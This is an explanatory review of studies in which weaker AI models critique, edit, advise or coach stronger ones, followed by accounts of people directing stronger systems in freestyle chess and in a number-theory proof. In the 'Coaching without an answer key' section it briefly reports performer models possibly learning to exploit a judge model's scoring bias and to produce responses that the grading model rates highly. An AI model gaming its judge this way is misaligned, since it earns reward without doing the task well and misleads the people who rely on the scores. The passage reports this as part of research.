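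Keeping a history of failed attempts may also have helped. With it, the models solved 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points more of the 47 problems, but the uncertainty ranges extend down to no difference. Tabassum and colleagues describe the critic as supplying "critique and repair" but also credit the generator with incorporating the feedback, so their system doesn't clearly fit either design.

### Training the performer on the critiques

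A performer that needs a critic for every answer is expensive to run. Jin and colleagues therefore trained the strong model to answer as though it had already heard the critique:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak model comments on each answer, and the strong model revises it.
3. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
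4. The strong model then learns to imitate a copy of itself that can see the critique.

In the last step, the two copies go through the original answer token by token. Suppose the copy with the critique gives the word "however" a probability of 70%, and the copy without the critique gives it 20%. Training moves the 20% towards 70%. The critic then comments on new answers from the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

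The third step requires someone to know the right answers, so this version of the method wouldn't work on problems too hard for the supervisor to solve or judge, which are the problems Jin and colleagues present the method for. When the right answers are known, developers could also train the model directly on its own correct revisions, whether or not a critique led to them.

The reported gains are modest. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% at its peak. On 121 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% halfway through training, then fell back to 39.3% by the end. The researchers report the peak scores, which they found by testing repeatedly on the same questions, so these scores probably overstate the improvement. They compare the trained model only with the model before training, so it is unclear how much the critiques contributed.

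### Bigger critics and advice out of reach

If critiques help by being accurate and thorough, a larger model should be a more useful critic. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing a smaller critic with a larger one while keeping the performer and its first response the same. A judging model rated the critiques and how fully the performer followed them. All figures in the table are changes on a ten-point scale.

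| Performer | Critic's size, in billions of parameters | Rating of the critique | How fully the performer followed it | Improvement in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8 → 32 | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 32 | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 → 32 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 → 70 | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 70 | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

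Larger critics wrote better-rated critiques every time, and all five performers improved more with them. The gains for the two Llama models equal about 1.4 points on the 100-point scale, more than Qwen3-8B gained from revising without a critique. Kim and colleagues somewhat understate this effect when they conclude that the better critiques made little difference to the revisions.

Qwen3-32B is the only performer in the table that was larger than one of its critics. Replacing its eight-billion-parameter critic with a copy of itself improved its revisions by just 0.02 points. The smaller critic was about as useful as the copy, although both may have been of little use.

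Kim and colleagues also kept the critique the same and changed the performer. Larger performers followed it more closely and improved the response by 0.31 to 0.56 points more than smaller ones. But they were revising a smaller model's draft, and a better writer would probably improve such a draft without any critique.

A critique may sound excellent and still recommend more changes than the performer can make. In one example, Qwen3-8B had written a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the plot. A critic of the same size suggested adding a former rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the performer largely did so. The 32-billion-parameter critic suggested reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue so that they all fitted together. The performer added a few symbols and left the rest mostly undone. The larger critic's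 critique was rated higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the performer scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

The researchers picked this example because it shows the problem clearly, but on average the larger critics' advice was only slightly harder to follow, and the revisions based on it were still slightly better. A performer may gain more from carrying out half of an ambitious plan than from completing a trivial one.

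Experts' abstract advice to novices can fail for a similar reason. A weaker critic is less likely to have this problem, because a stronger performer can probably carry out most changes the critic can think of. The greater danger is that the changes are wrong or not worth making.

Training can make a critic's advice fit its performer. Kim and colleagues started with a critic the same size as the performer. The critic wrote four critiques of each response, and the performer revised the response after each one. A judge scored whether the critique had identified a real weakness, whether the performer had followed it, and whether that aspect of the response had improved. Training made the critic more likely to write the kinds of critique that scored higher.

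This critic, rewarded both for how good its critiques looked and for the performer's success, improved responses by 2.78 points, compared with 1.49 for an untrained critic 15 times its size. Rewarding critiques only for how good they looked improved responses by 1.90 points, and rewarding them only for the performer's success improved responses by 2.11.

The small critic still learned from the large model's judgments, because the same 120-billion-parameter model that served as the untrained critic also scored the critiques during training. The result shows the value of training a critic for its job, but not that small models naturally make better critics.

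Kim and colleagues then trained the performer to prefer its revised responses to its first ones. Its score without any critic rose from 72.3 to 76.0 when the revisions were based on the trained critic's advice, and to 75.4 when they were based on the large critic's. Three people compared the two resulting models on 50 prompts without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the model taught with the trained critic on 35 prompts and the other model on seven.

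A critic was more useful when it had trained with the same performer it later critiqued. A critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.6 points, while critics trained with performers of three and four billion parameters raised it by 2.3 and 2.8. Retraining the critic as the performer improved also helped, and brought the performer's final score to 76.7. Human coaches may also have to change their advice as a pupil improves, since an old weakness may be gone and a suggestion that was once too difficult may now be realistic.

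### When the weaker model writes the final answer

Researchers can easily confuse the roles of critic and editor when they measure the quality of a critique. One way to grade a critique is to check whether the critic correctly judges the answer to be right or wrong. In *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people examined critiques graded this way, and about a third of those with a correct verdict were poor.

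Tang and colleagues therefore grade a critique by the corrected answer it leads to, but the critic writes that answer, so it is acting as an editor. A weak model that noticed a real mistake but couldn't fix it would get no credit, even though a stronger performer might have fixed it easily.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, studied editors on a much larger scale. They formed 48 pairs from 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, across mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. The models in each pair edited each other's answers, for a total of 96 combinations. The editor saw the question, the full answer and a warning that the answer might be wrong. It had to keep the answer if it was correct and fix it otherwise.

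When the weaker model edited the stronger one's answers, the results were clearly worse than the stronger model's own in 22 of 48 cases and clearly better in only eight. On average, accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points.

| Subject | Average change in accuracy | Worse | No clear difference | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −1.3 points | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | +0.1 points | 4 | 3 | 5 |
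| Programming | −4.0 points | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Reasoning | −1.1 points | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The worst case was in programming, where a three-billion-parameter model lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 12 points. A weak editor can break a working program with one unnecessary change.

Stronger editors improved the weaker models' answers by an average of 7.6 points, but the results were still 3.1 points worse than the stronger models' own answers. Only one stronger editor out of 48 clearly beat its own unaided accuracy. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 33.2 points, but would have scored another 6.4 points higher by solving the problems itself. A gain over the first answer therefore doesn't show that editing was worthwhile.

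### Anchoring

These editors lost accuracy largely because of anchoring, the pull towards an answer one has just seen. One question was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of primes, such as 9, which has the divisors 1, 3 and 9. The largest prime whose square is below 1,000 is 31, and there are 11 primes up to 31, so the answer is 11.

Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, answered 11 when it worked alone. When it edited Llama's answer, it correctly wrote that the list should include primes up to 31, but then copied Llama's list and also answered 10.

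This happened often. On questions that only the editor could answer correctly on its own, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model was the editor and 17% when the weaker model was. When the final answer was wrong, it was usually the other model's wrong answer.

Zhang and Shrestha ruled out the possibility that models simply get confused when they check an answer. Qwen3-8B had correctly answered 254 questions that Ministral-8B, the weaker model, got wrong. When Qwen checked its own answers to those questions, it kept 253 of them. When it edited Ministral's answers instead, it got only 157 right. Ministral had correctly answered 22 questions that Qwen got wrong. It kept all 22 answers when it checked its own work, but got none right when it edited Qwen's.

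Asking the editor to solve the problem first didn't help. The editor kept 55% of its right answers with this instruction and 61% without it. The other model's answer was already in the prompt and often influenced the editor's supposedly independent solution. In mathematics, the editor often skipped the step. A human reviewer who wants an independent opinion should also work out an answer before looking at anyone else's.

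However, anchoring partly helps a weaker editor. The stronger model is usually right when the two disagree, so an editor that always used its own answer would lower the result to its own level. Weaker editors kept the performer's answer in 85% of the cases where only the performer was right, and the damage came from the other 15%, where they changed a correct answer.

Among pairs with similar accuracy, helpful and harmful editors were about equally good at using their own correct answers. The main difference was that helpful editors preserved 92% of the answers that only the performer had got right, while harmful editors preserved 72%.

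### How much a weaker model could add

A weaker model can sometimes solve a problem that defeats the stronger one. The share of questions on which this happens is called the headroom. It is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two models' separate answers. If the headroom is h, the stronger model must be the only one right on h + gap of the questions, because the gap is the difference between their accuracies. The two models then differ in correctness on a share 2h + gap, which we can call their disagreement, so

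h = (disagreement − gap) / 2

Suppose the stronger model gets 80% of questions right and the weaker one 72%, and exactly one of them is right on 20%. The gap is 8 points, so the headroom is (20 − 8)/2 = 6 points. Out of 100 questions:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 66 |
| Only the stronger model right | 14 |
| Only the weaker model right | 6 |
| Both wrong | 14 |

Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 86%. But a typical weaker editor in the study would lose 15% of the 14 answers that only the stronger model had right, or 2.1, and add 17% of the 6 that only the weaker model had right, or 1.0. Editing also lowered the score by an average of 0.5 points on questions where the models were both right or both wrong. The final score would be about 78.4%, 1.6 points below the stronger model alone.

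To break even, this editor would have to contribute about 43% of its own right answers instead of 17%, or spoil far fewer of the performer's. Breaking even gets harder as the gap between the models grows. When the models were at least 14 points apart, the stronger model alone was right on 30% of questions, compared with 14% for closer pairs. Weaker editors spoiled about the same share of these answers in both groups, but the wide-gap group had about twice as many to spoil. Ten of the 13 weaker editors in that group made the results clearly worse.

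A small gap doesn't guarantee success either. Among the 26 pairs less than eight points apart, the weaker editor clearly helped in seven and clearly did harm in seven.

### Choosing between two answers

The average pair had a headroom of 7.5 points, so the weaker models did have something to contribute. Zhang and Shrestha got better results by having both models answer separately and a small program pick one of the answers. The program estimates which answer is more likely to be right, using features such as the answers' length, the probabilities the models gave to their own words, and whether the two answers agree.

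This takes two model calls, the same as editing. It was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone and 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model edit. It wasn't clearly worse than editing in any pair, and it cost less because the editor has to read the other model's whole answer.

The program had to learn from questions with known answers, 1,000 for each pair in mathematics and knowledge. A simpler rule needs no known answers. It chooses the answer whose words were given higher probabilities by the model that wrote them, but it scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. As Zhang and Shrestha point out, people also need known answers to find out which model is stronger, though a few dozen questions would probably be enough when the gap is large. Without plenty of known answers, it is probably best to use the stronger model alone.

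Even with them, the program recovered only about 15% of the headroom. A separate commercial AI judge that read both answers did better, beating the stronger model by 4.1 points. But on the questions that only one of the two models had got right, the weaker model did even worse when it saw both answers and wrote a final one than when it edited the stronger model's answer.

Zhang and Shrestha tested models that are small by current standards, on English questions that a program can grade. They mostly turned off the models' ability to reason at length before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B mostly stopped copying the weaker Llama's mistakes in mathematics. But when it edited a larger model's work, it still gave up about a third of the right answers that only it had found. Three models with reasoning on each solved 96% to 98% of the problems alone, which left too little room to measure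 whether editing helped.

### Other differences between the two designs

The evidence suggests that a weaker model should comment and never edit, but the studies differ in much more than who writes the final answer, so other differences may explain their results.

The most important difference is that the strong model gets a second attempt in the critic design, but answers only once in the editor design, where the weaker model produces the final answer. Some or all of the critic design's advantage may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. To find out, researchers could test both designs with the same pairs of models and the same questions, and add a control group in which the strong model revises its answer after a prompt that gives no feedback.

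The critic and the editors also worked on different tasks. The critic's one large gain came on IFEval, where a performer can easily correct a missed instruction once it looks for one. The editors worked on problems where finding the mistake is often as hard as solving the problem. Their effect varied by task, with no clear effect on average in general knowledge and the most harm in programming.

Jin and colleagues tried two pairs of models on three tests, while Zhang and Shrestha tried 48 pairs. In eight of the 48, the weaker editor improved on the stronger model, so someone who had tried only two or three pairs might have concluded that weak editors help. Jin and colleagues' results with a weaker critic may also look less impressive once researchers have tried more pairs.

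The prompts also gave the weaker models different jobs. An editor has to produce a complete answer and may introduce a mistake when rewriting a part that was fine, while a critic can comment on just one doubtful step. But a performer can accept a bad comment too readily, as the worst critiques on GPQA show.

Both studies used the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, but their results don't show that commenting works better than editing on this kind of problem. The weak critic raised accuracy on GPQA by 1.5 points, which is only about three questions. Weaker editors lowered accuracy across the reasoning tests by 1.1 points on average, but GPQA made up less than a quarter of those questions, and the two studies used different models.

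## Small models trained to coach larger ones

Most of the weaker critics and editors in these experiments were not trained for the job, unlike the critic that Kim and colleagues trained for a particular performer. If coaching is a separate skill, a small model might learn it without becoming good at the task itself. Several groups have tried to train such coaches, mostly by rewarding them based on what the performer does next.

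### A coach that writes notes

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, train a coach in four steps:

1. The performer, whose parameters stay frozen, attempts a problem.
2. The coach reads the problem and the whole attempt, and writes short notes on what went wrong, what is worth keeping and what to try next.
3. The performer tries again with the notes in its prompt.
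4. A program checks the new answer. The coach earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The coach writes eight sets of notes on each attempt, and the performer tries the problem again with each set. If three of the eight lead to a correct answer, training makes the coach more likely to write notes like those three. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the coach learns nothing from that problem, because no set did better than another.

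The tests were mathematics problems and two simple games. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a three-by-three board with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. Chen and colleagues left some rules out of the games' instructions, so the performer had to discover them by playing. In self-refinement, the performer rereads its own attempt and revises it without a coach.

| Task | Parameters, in billions | Performer alone | Self-refinement | Untrained coach | Trained coach |
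|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1.7 | 7.4% | 36.5% | 23.4% | 65.4% |
| Sokoban | 4 | 3.8% | 10.6% | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 61.4% | 54.3% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 67.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 8 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 82.9% |

Training the coach made the biggest difference in the games. There, the untrained coach's notes helped less than rereading the whole attempt, so they presumably left out something useful. One typical set of FrozenLake notes gives the positions of both holes and a four-move route to the goal, so the coach is giving the performer a solution to copy rather than prompting it to find one.

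In mathematics, the untrained coach produced between 61% and 86% of the trained coach's gain. Much of the gain may also come from having more tokens to reason with. Doubling the limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt, without a coach, raised the four-billion-parameter model from 67.7% to 77.0%, close to the 78.6% it reached with the trained coach. The smallest model did as well with the doubled limit as with the coach.

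More rounds of notes helped further. By the tenth attempt, the performer won 73.0% of FrozenLake games with the trained coach and 28.4% with the untrained one. In mathematics, the four-billion-parameter model reached 82.6%, compared with 75.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that coaching uses extra computation more effectively than doubling the limit. However, ten attempts can also use far more computation.

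### How weak the coaches were

In all these runs, the coach and the performer started as copies of the same model, so the coach wasn't weaker at first. It may even have ended up stronger than the performer, since getting better at solving the problem could help it write notes that lead to right answers. Chen and colleagues don't report how well the trained coaches do the tasks themselves.

One test compared coaches with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each trained to help the same 4-billion-parameter performer with mathematics. All three led to similar accuracy, both after one round of notes and after nine. This is encouraging for weaker coaches, because the smallest model solves fewer problems alone than the performer does. But the gap is only about six points, and training a coach adds only about four points in mathematics, so the coach's size could make little difference. The same test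 on the games would be more informative.

The notes also had to be about the problem the performer was solving. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained coaches to write notes that would help with other problems. Performers received notes from 64 mathematics problems while working on 250 different ones. The smallest performer's accuracy fell from 64.4% without notes to 51.3% with them, and the middle-sized one's fell from 71.0% to 63.7%. The largest performer's rose slightly, from 77.2% to 78.4%. An untrained coach's notes lowered the smallest performer's accuracy even further, to 49.9%, so training the coach didn't cause the drop. The smaller performers seem to have been worse at ignoring advice that didn't apply.

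General notes did help in the games, because the rules are the same on every board. But one set of supposedly general FrozenLake notes recommends a fixed route, which leads into a hole on the board described in the notes with the four-move solution.

### Advisors for commercial models

Users of a commercial model usually can't change its parameters, but they can use their own small model to add advice to its prompt. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small Qwen models, including one with seven billion parameters, to advise cheap commercial models. They then used the same advisors with stronger models, without further training.

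| Task | Cheaper performer | With advisor | Stronger performer | With the same advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, correct | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang, score out of 100 | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Steps taken on software problems | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 | 26.3 |

The tax result is less reliable than it looks because the test had only 25 questions, and GPT-5.2's gain amounts to about five of them. But training the advisor clearly mattered, since GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell to 52.0% with an untrained one.

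In the tax task, the advisor saw the performer's first attempt before giving advice. Asawa and colleagues found that it learned better this way than when it saw only the question, though they give no figures for the comparison. An advisor that sees an attempt can check the performer's calculation, which is easier than working out how to do it. Its advice is also less likely to mislead the performer, since it is tied to what the performer actually did. However, the first attempt doubles the number of calls to the performer.

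Training also changed the kind of advice the advisor gave. For one software bug, the untrained advisor wrote a four-step plan that included a guess at the fix, while the trained advisor only told the stronger model to search the code for the word "statistics" and look there first. In a variant where the stronger model could choose when to request advice, it rarely did.

Some of these advisors supply information that the performer lacks. In one task, the performer had to write reviews for five named users without being told the length each one wanted. For a user who wanted ten words, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 at first and 8 to 10 after training. An advisor can pass on these preferences without being skilled at writing reviews. On a standard set of mathematics problems, which had no such information to discover, a trained advisor gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement.

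On the translation task, an advisor with three billion parameters raised the score of a model with seven billion from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the larger model itself raised its score to 42.4, so the advisor achieved about 70% of that gain without changing the larger model.

### Advising better than the performer itself

*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that coaching is a separate skill. The researchers trained eight-billion-parameter advisors for two much more capable models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test was BFCL-v3, in which a model must complete tasks by using software tools over several turns. Before each turn, the advisor could give advice or stay silent.

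| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Small model, untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Another copy of the performer | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Small model, trained on results only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Small model, trained on results and selected corrections | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The small model's advice was slightly harmful at first, but after training it was more useful than advice from a second copy of the performer. Agrawal and colleagues don't say how well the small model would do these tasks alone, but it is very unlikely to match either performer.

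The corrections in the last row come from a separate model that reads the record of a failed task and suggests better advice. Suppose the performer searches for flights well but guesses the passenger's ID number when booking. The separate model may suggest telling the performer to look up the number, and may also suggest more detailed advice about the search. Both are sensible, but only the first would change the result.

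Agrawal and colleagues try to discard corrections to advice that made little difference to the performer's response. The advisor estimates how likely that response was with and without the original advice. If the two estimates are close, the advisor doesn't learn from the correction. Gemini scored 62.7% when the advisor learned from every correction and 62.9% when it learned from a random selection. About four fifths of the gain over training on results alone came from choosing the right corrections. Human coaches might also benefit from spending less time perfecting advice that their pupils don't need.

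An advisor can also learn from examples of good advice. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a larger model read a performer's graded answers and write the advice that would have helped. He then trained an eight-billion-parameter advisor to produce such advice from the question alone. The advisor raised a financial research system's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. The system's own high-effort setting reached 56.0% but cost more. Koyluoglu works for the company that makes the system.

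### Designing how the stronger model works

A weaker model can help before the performer receives any question, by deciding how the performer should work. *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write workflows, which are short programs that determine what to ask a stronger model, how many answers to collect and how to combine them. Each workflow runs on questions with known answers. The smaller model receives the workflow's accuracy and some of its failures, then writes a new version. In training, a workflow earned a reward of 1 if it beat every earlier version, 0.5 if it beat only the last one, and 0 otherwise.

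The largest gain was on GSM Hard, a set of school word problems with awkwardly large numbers. GPT-4o mini scored 76.6% with the trained designer's workflow, 60.6% with an untrained designer's, and 52.5% with the best rival method. The workflow also helped stronger models, raising GPT-4o from 55.0% to 77.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 53.8% to 78.2%. Training the designer helped much less on programming problems, adding 0.8 points on one test and 2.7 on another.

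The GSM Hard workflow has the model write five short programs to solve the problem, runs them and takes the most common result. Collecting five answers without running code scored only 45.0%, so most of the benefit seems to come from letting the computer do the arithmetic. To discover this, the designer needed a way to find out which arrangement worked, but it didn't need to be better at mathematics than GPT-4o.

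In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) report a similar transfer for office tasks. They improved a set of tools and instructions by testing them with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average success rose from 29.2% to 78.0%. They then gave the same tools to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Task | Gemini with the original tools | Gemini with the tools developed for Qwen |
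|---|---|---|
| Stock alerts | 51.7% | 94.4% |
| Website management | 71.1% | 85.6% |
| Browser automation | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Anomaly detection | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Code refactoring | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Payroll auditing | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Budget approval | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Average | 84.4% | 93.6% |

Two thirds of the average gain comes from stock alerts, where the original setup had no tool for listing the whole catalog. The new setup added one and required the model to deal with every item that was running low.

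Gemini itself proposed these improvements after reading Qwen's failures, and an automatic test kept the changes that raised Qwen's score. Qwen's failures showed where the tools were poor, as an inexperienced employee's mistakes might show that a form is confusing. Yu and colleagues didn't also develop a set of tools by testing them with Gemini, so we can't tell whether Qwen was a better tester than Gemini would have been.

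### What the training depends on

All these methods use many trials. Chen and colleagues trained each of the two smaller mathematics coaches for 100 rounds, with 64 problems per round and eight sets of notes per problem. That makes 51,200 sets of notes per coach, each with its own reward. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training one advisor takes about 32,000 answers from the performer. That would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model, so they trained with cheaper ones.

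Training usually produces a coach that suits one performer best. Agrawal and colleagues' advisors still helped when they were switched between Gemini and Claude, but less than an advisor trained for the new performer. Tools can become just as closely fitted to one performer. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate Gemini's successful work with the improved tools, Qwen's average success fell from 78.0% to 63.1%, although the same kind of training had raised its success with the original tools. Qwen had learned Gemini's way of planning but couldn't carry it out, and the tools no longer suited Qwen. In one payroll task, it wrote the correct result, then viewed the same output 29 times and never finished.

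The training also depends on a verifier. Coaches that write notes or advice can work without one after training, but a workflow designer needs questions with known answers for every new task.

### Coaching without an answer key

One option is to train a coach on tasks where a program can check the answers, then use it on tasks where no program can. This works only if coaching skill carries over between tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a coach on mathematics and tested it on FrozenLake, where it raised the performer's success rate to 26.3%, from 23.4% with an untrained coach. With a coach trained on FrozenLake itself, the performer had reached 65.4%. They describe the carryover from mathematics as a general coaching ability, but most of what a coach learns seems specific to the task. Agrawal and colleagues' advisors raised scores on four unfamiliar tests of tool use by 2.7 points for Gemini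 and 3.6 for Claude, compared with no advisor.

Another option is to replace the answer key with a model's judgment. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, had GPT-4o write a list of criteria for each of 7,500 open-ended requests. A coach model compared the performer's response with the criteria and wrote general advice, and the performer was trained to respond as though it had that advice. An eight-billion-parameter model coached by a copy of itself raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.5% to 40.0%, compared with 37.3% when the copy gave only a score from 1 to 10. With GPT-4o as coach, scores worked slightly better than advice on this test. The coaches had no training in coaching. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the performer may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-4o rates highly, although the trends were similar with a stronger judge.

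Performers can learn to exploit such a judge. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, used a Gemini model to score every action of smaller models on data-science tasks. The Gemini model gave higher scores on tasks that involved predicting numbers than on those that involved sorting items into categories. Late in training, success on the sorting tasks fell from 9 runs in 16 to 7, while success on the number tasks held steady. Li and colleagues suspect that the performers had adapted to the coach's bias, but a difference of two runs could easily be chance. They expect weaker coaches to work too, with noisier scores, but didn't test any. They leave open what could train the coach itself.

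A human coach faces the same difficulty. Suppose a better explanation raises a pupil's chance of getting the next shot right from 60% to 70%. A coach would have to try each explanation about 350 times to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At ten tries a week, that takes more than a year, and the pupil will have changed in the meantime. The AI coach can compare eight sets of notes on the same attempt, and the performer uses each set without remembering the others. Human coaches also misremember what they said, and pupils' opinions of advice are a poor guide to whether it helped.

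However, the AI coaches get clean feedback because their goal is easier. Most are rewarded for the performer's results on the current task, and the performer learns nothing that lasts. A human coach who judged every remark by the pupil's next attempt might also learn to give the answer, which could leave the pupil worse at finding it alone.

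## People directing AI systems that outperform them

Small models learned to coach larger ones over tens of thousands of scored attempts. People who direct an AI system that outperforms them get far less practice, but they may contribute something a small model can't, such as a good question. Chess players tried directing stronger systems early, because chess programs overtook the best players about twenty years ago.

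### Two amateurs and three computers

In 1998 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Topalov in a match in which both could consult a chess program during the games. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Kasparov explained in the New York Review of Books in 2010 that the machine had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a freestyle tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with several computers each, but two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that in the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 points to 1.5. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400. By the Elo formula, Cramton playing alone would score about one point in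 195 games against someone rated 2600.

Two versions of Hydra, a powerful machine with special chess hardware, also went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Kasparov attributes the winners' success to their skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concludes that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

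Stephen and Cramton's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) describes the winners' process. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then investigated different moves on different computers. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew which kinds of positions each engine tended to misjudge.

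Much of their advantage in the decisive game came from work they had done beforehand. They chose an opening that Dobrov wouldn't expect and that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games between engines. Their 16th move came from a correspondence game that Stephen had found months earlier. Because players got bonus time for each move, they had more time on their clock by then than at the start, while Dobrov had begun to think for minutes at a time. On move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine preferred because they thought another would force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square.

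"Better process" covers a lot of preparation as well as a good way of consulting engines during the game. Shakarov, Kasparov's own trainer, probably helped him in a similar way. It is also hard to tell whether the grandmasters' process was worse, because Kasparov infers this from the result, and the final consisted of three draws and one win. In an earlier match, the amateurs nearly lost one game and needed a fourth to go through. They got through several rounds against strong opposition, so luck is unlikely to explain everything, but one tournament can't support a general rule about people and machines.

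Two years later, a computer with 32 processors entered the sixth tournament in the series without human help and came first among 112 participants in the qualifying event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished sixth of ten teams in the final, which Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an International Master, won, as Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports. The best human-led teams could apparently still improve on a machine in 2007, but most entrants finished below an unaided machine with better hardware.

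### Human help with current engines

Chess engines now play at a rating of about 3600, according to ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. There is little evidence on whether a person can still improve an engine's moves at ordinary speeds. People have a better chance in correspondence chess, because players may spend days on a move and the rules allow engines. But figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show that decisive games have become rare even there.

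| World championship final | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 28th | 136 | 116 | 85.3% |
| 30th | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |

The 32nd final, which ended in 2022, had fewer wins through play than its results suggest. One player lost 13 of his 16 games, apparently most of them by forfeit. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports only one ordinary win in the other 120 games. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

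Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. He won one game because his opponent made a clerical error, and the other against the player who lost 13 games. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he describes how he used to beat people who had the same engines. In one game, an opening book recommended castling, and the engines of the time rated it highly because White ended up a pawn ahead. Edwards knew that Black could block the position and draw. He moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame, although the win was too many moves away for the engines to calculate.

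Better engines have nearly ended this. In the 32nd final, Edwards worked out a four-step plan for squeezing Sergey Osipov's position. He needed 37 moves to force one pawn to the square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so he tried another way and drew.

A run of draws doesn't prove that people add nothing, because no engine competes alone in these finals. All the players may be catching rare engine errors, which would leave none of them with an advantage. But some players presumably work much harder than others, and if that work still corrected many serious mistakes, the harder workers should sometimes beat those who do less.

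### Carlo Pagano and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

The best a chess player can do is win, or perhaps only draw against good play, but mathematicians always have another question to ask. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof its AI agents found with guidance from the number theorist Carlo Pagano.

A whole number factors into primes in only one way. This can fail in some larger number systems, called quadratic fields, and a finite group called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how these groups behave on average. One of their predictions is that, for each odd prime p, the average number of elements whose p-th power is the identity is exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields. Mathematicians had known this for p = 3 since 1971, but for p = 5 nobody had proved even that the average was finite.

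新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the paper's account of the collaboration. Cogentic, a system of many agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, first improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, then proved that the average for p = 5 is finite. The research team pushed it to find the exact value. Cogentic proved that the average is greater than 1, and finally that it equals 2.

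Only then had Pagano absorbed enough of the argument to see the main idea. He turned it into a general method for any odd prime and gave it back to the agents, which obtained three more results:

- a new proof of the 1971 theorem;
- a bound for p = 3 which implies that 3 divides the size of the class group for a positive proportion of quadratic fields;
- a better bound for p = 7, found by a second system, Aletheia2.

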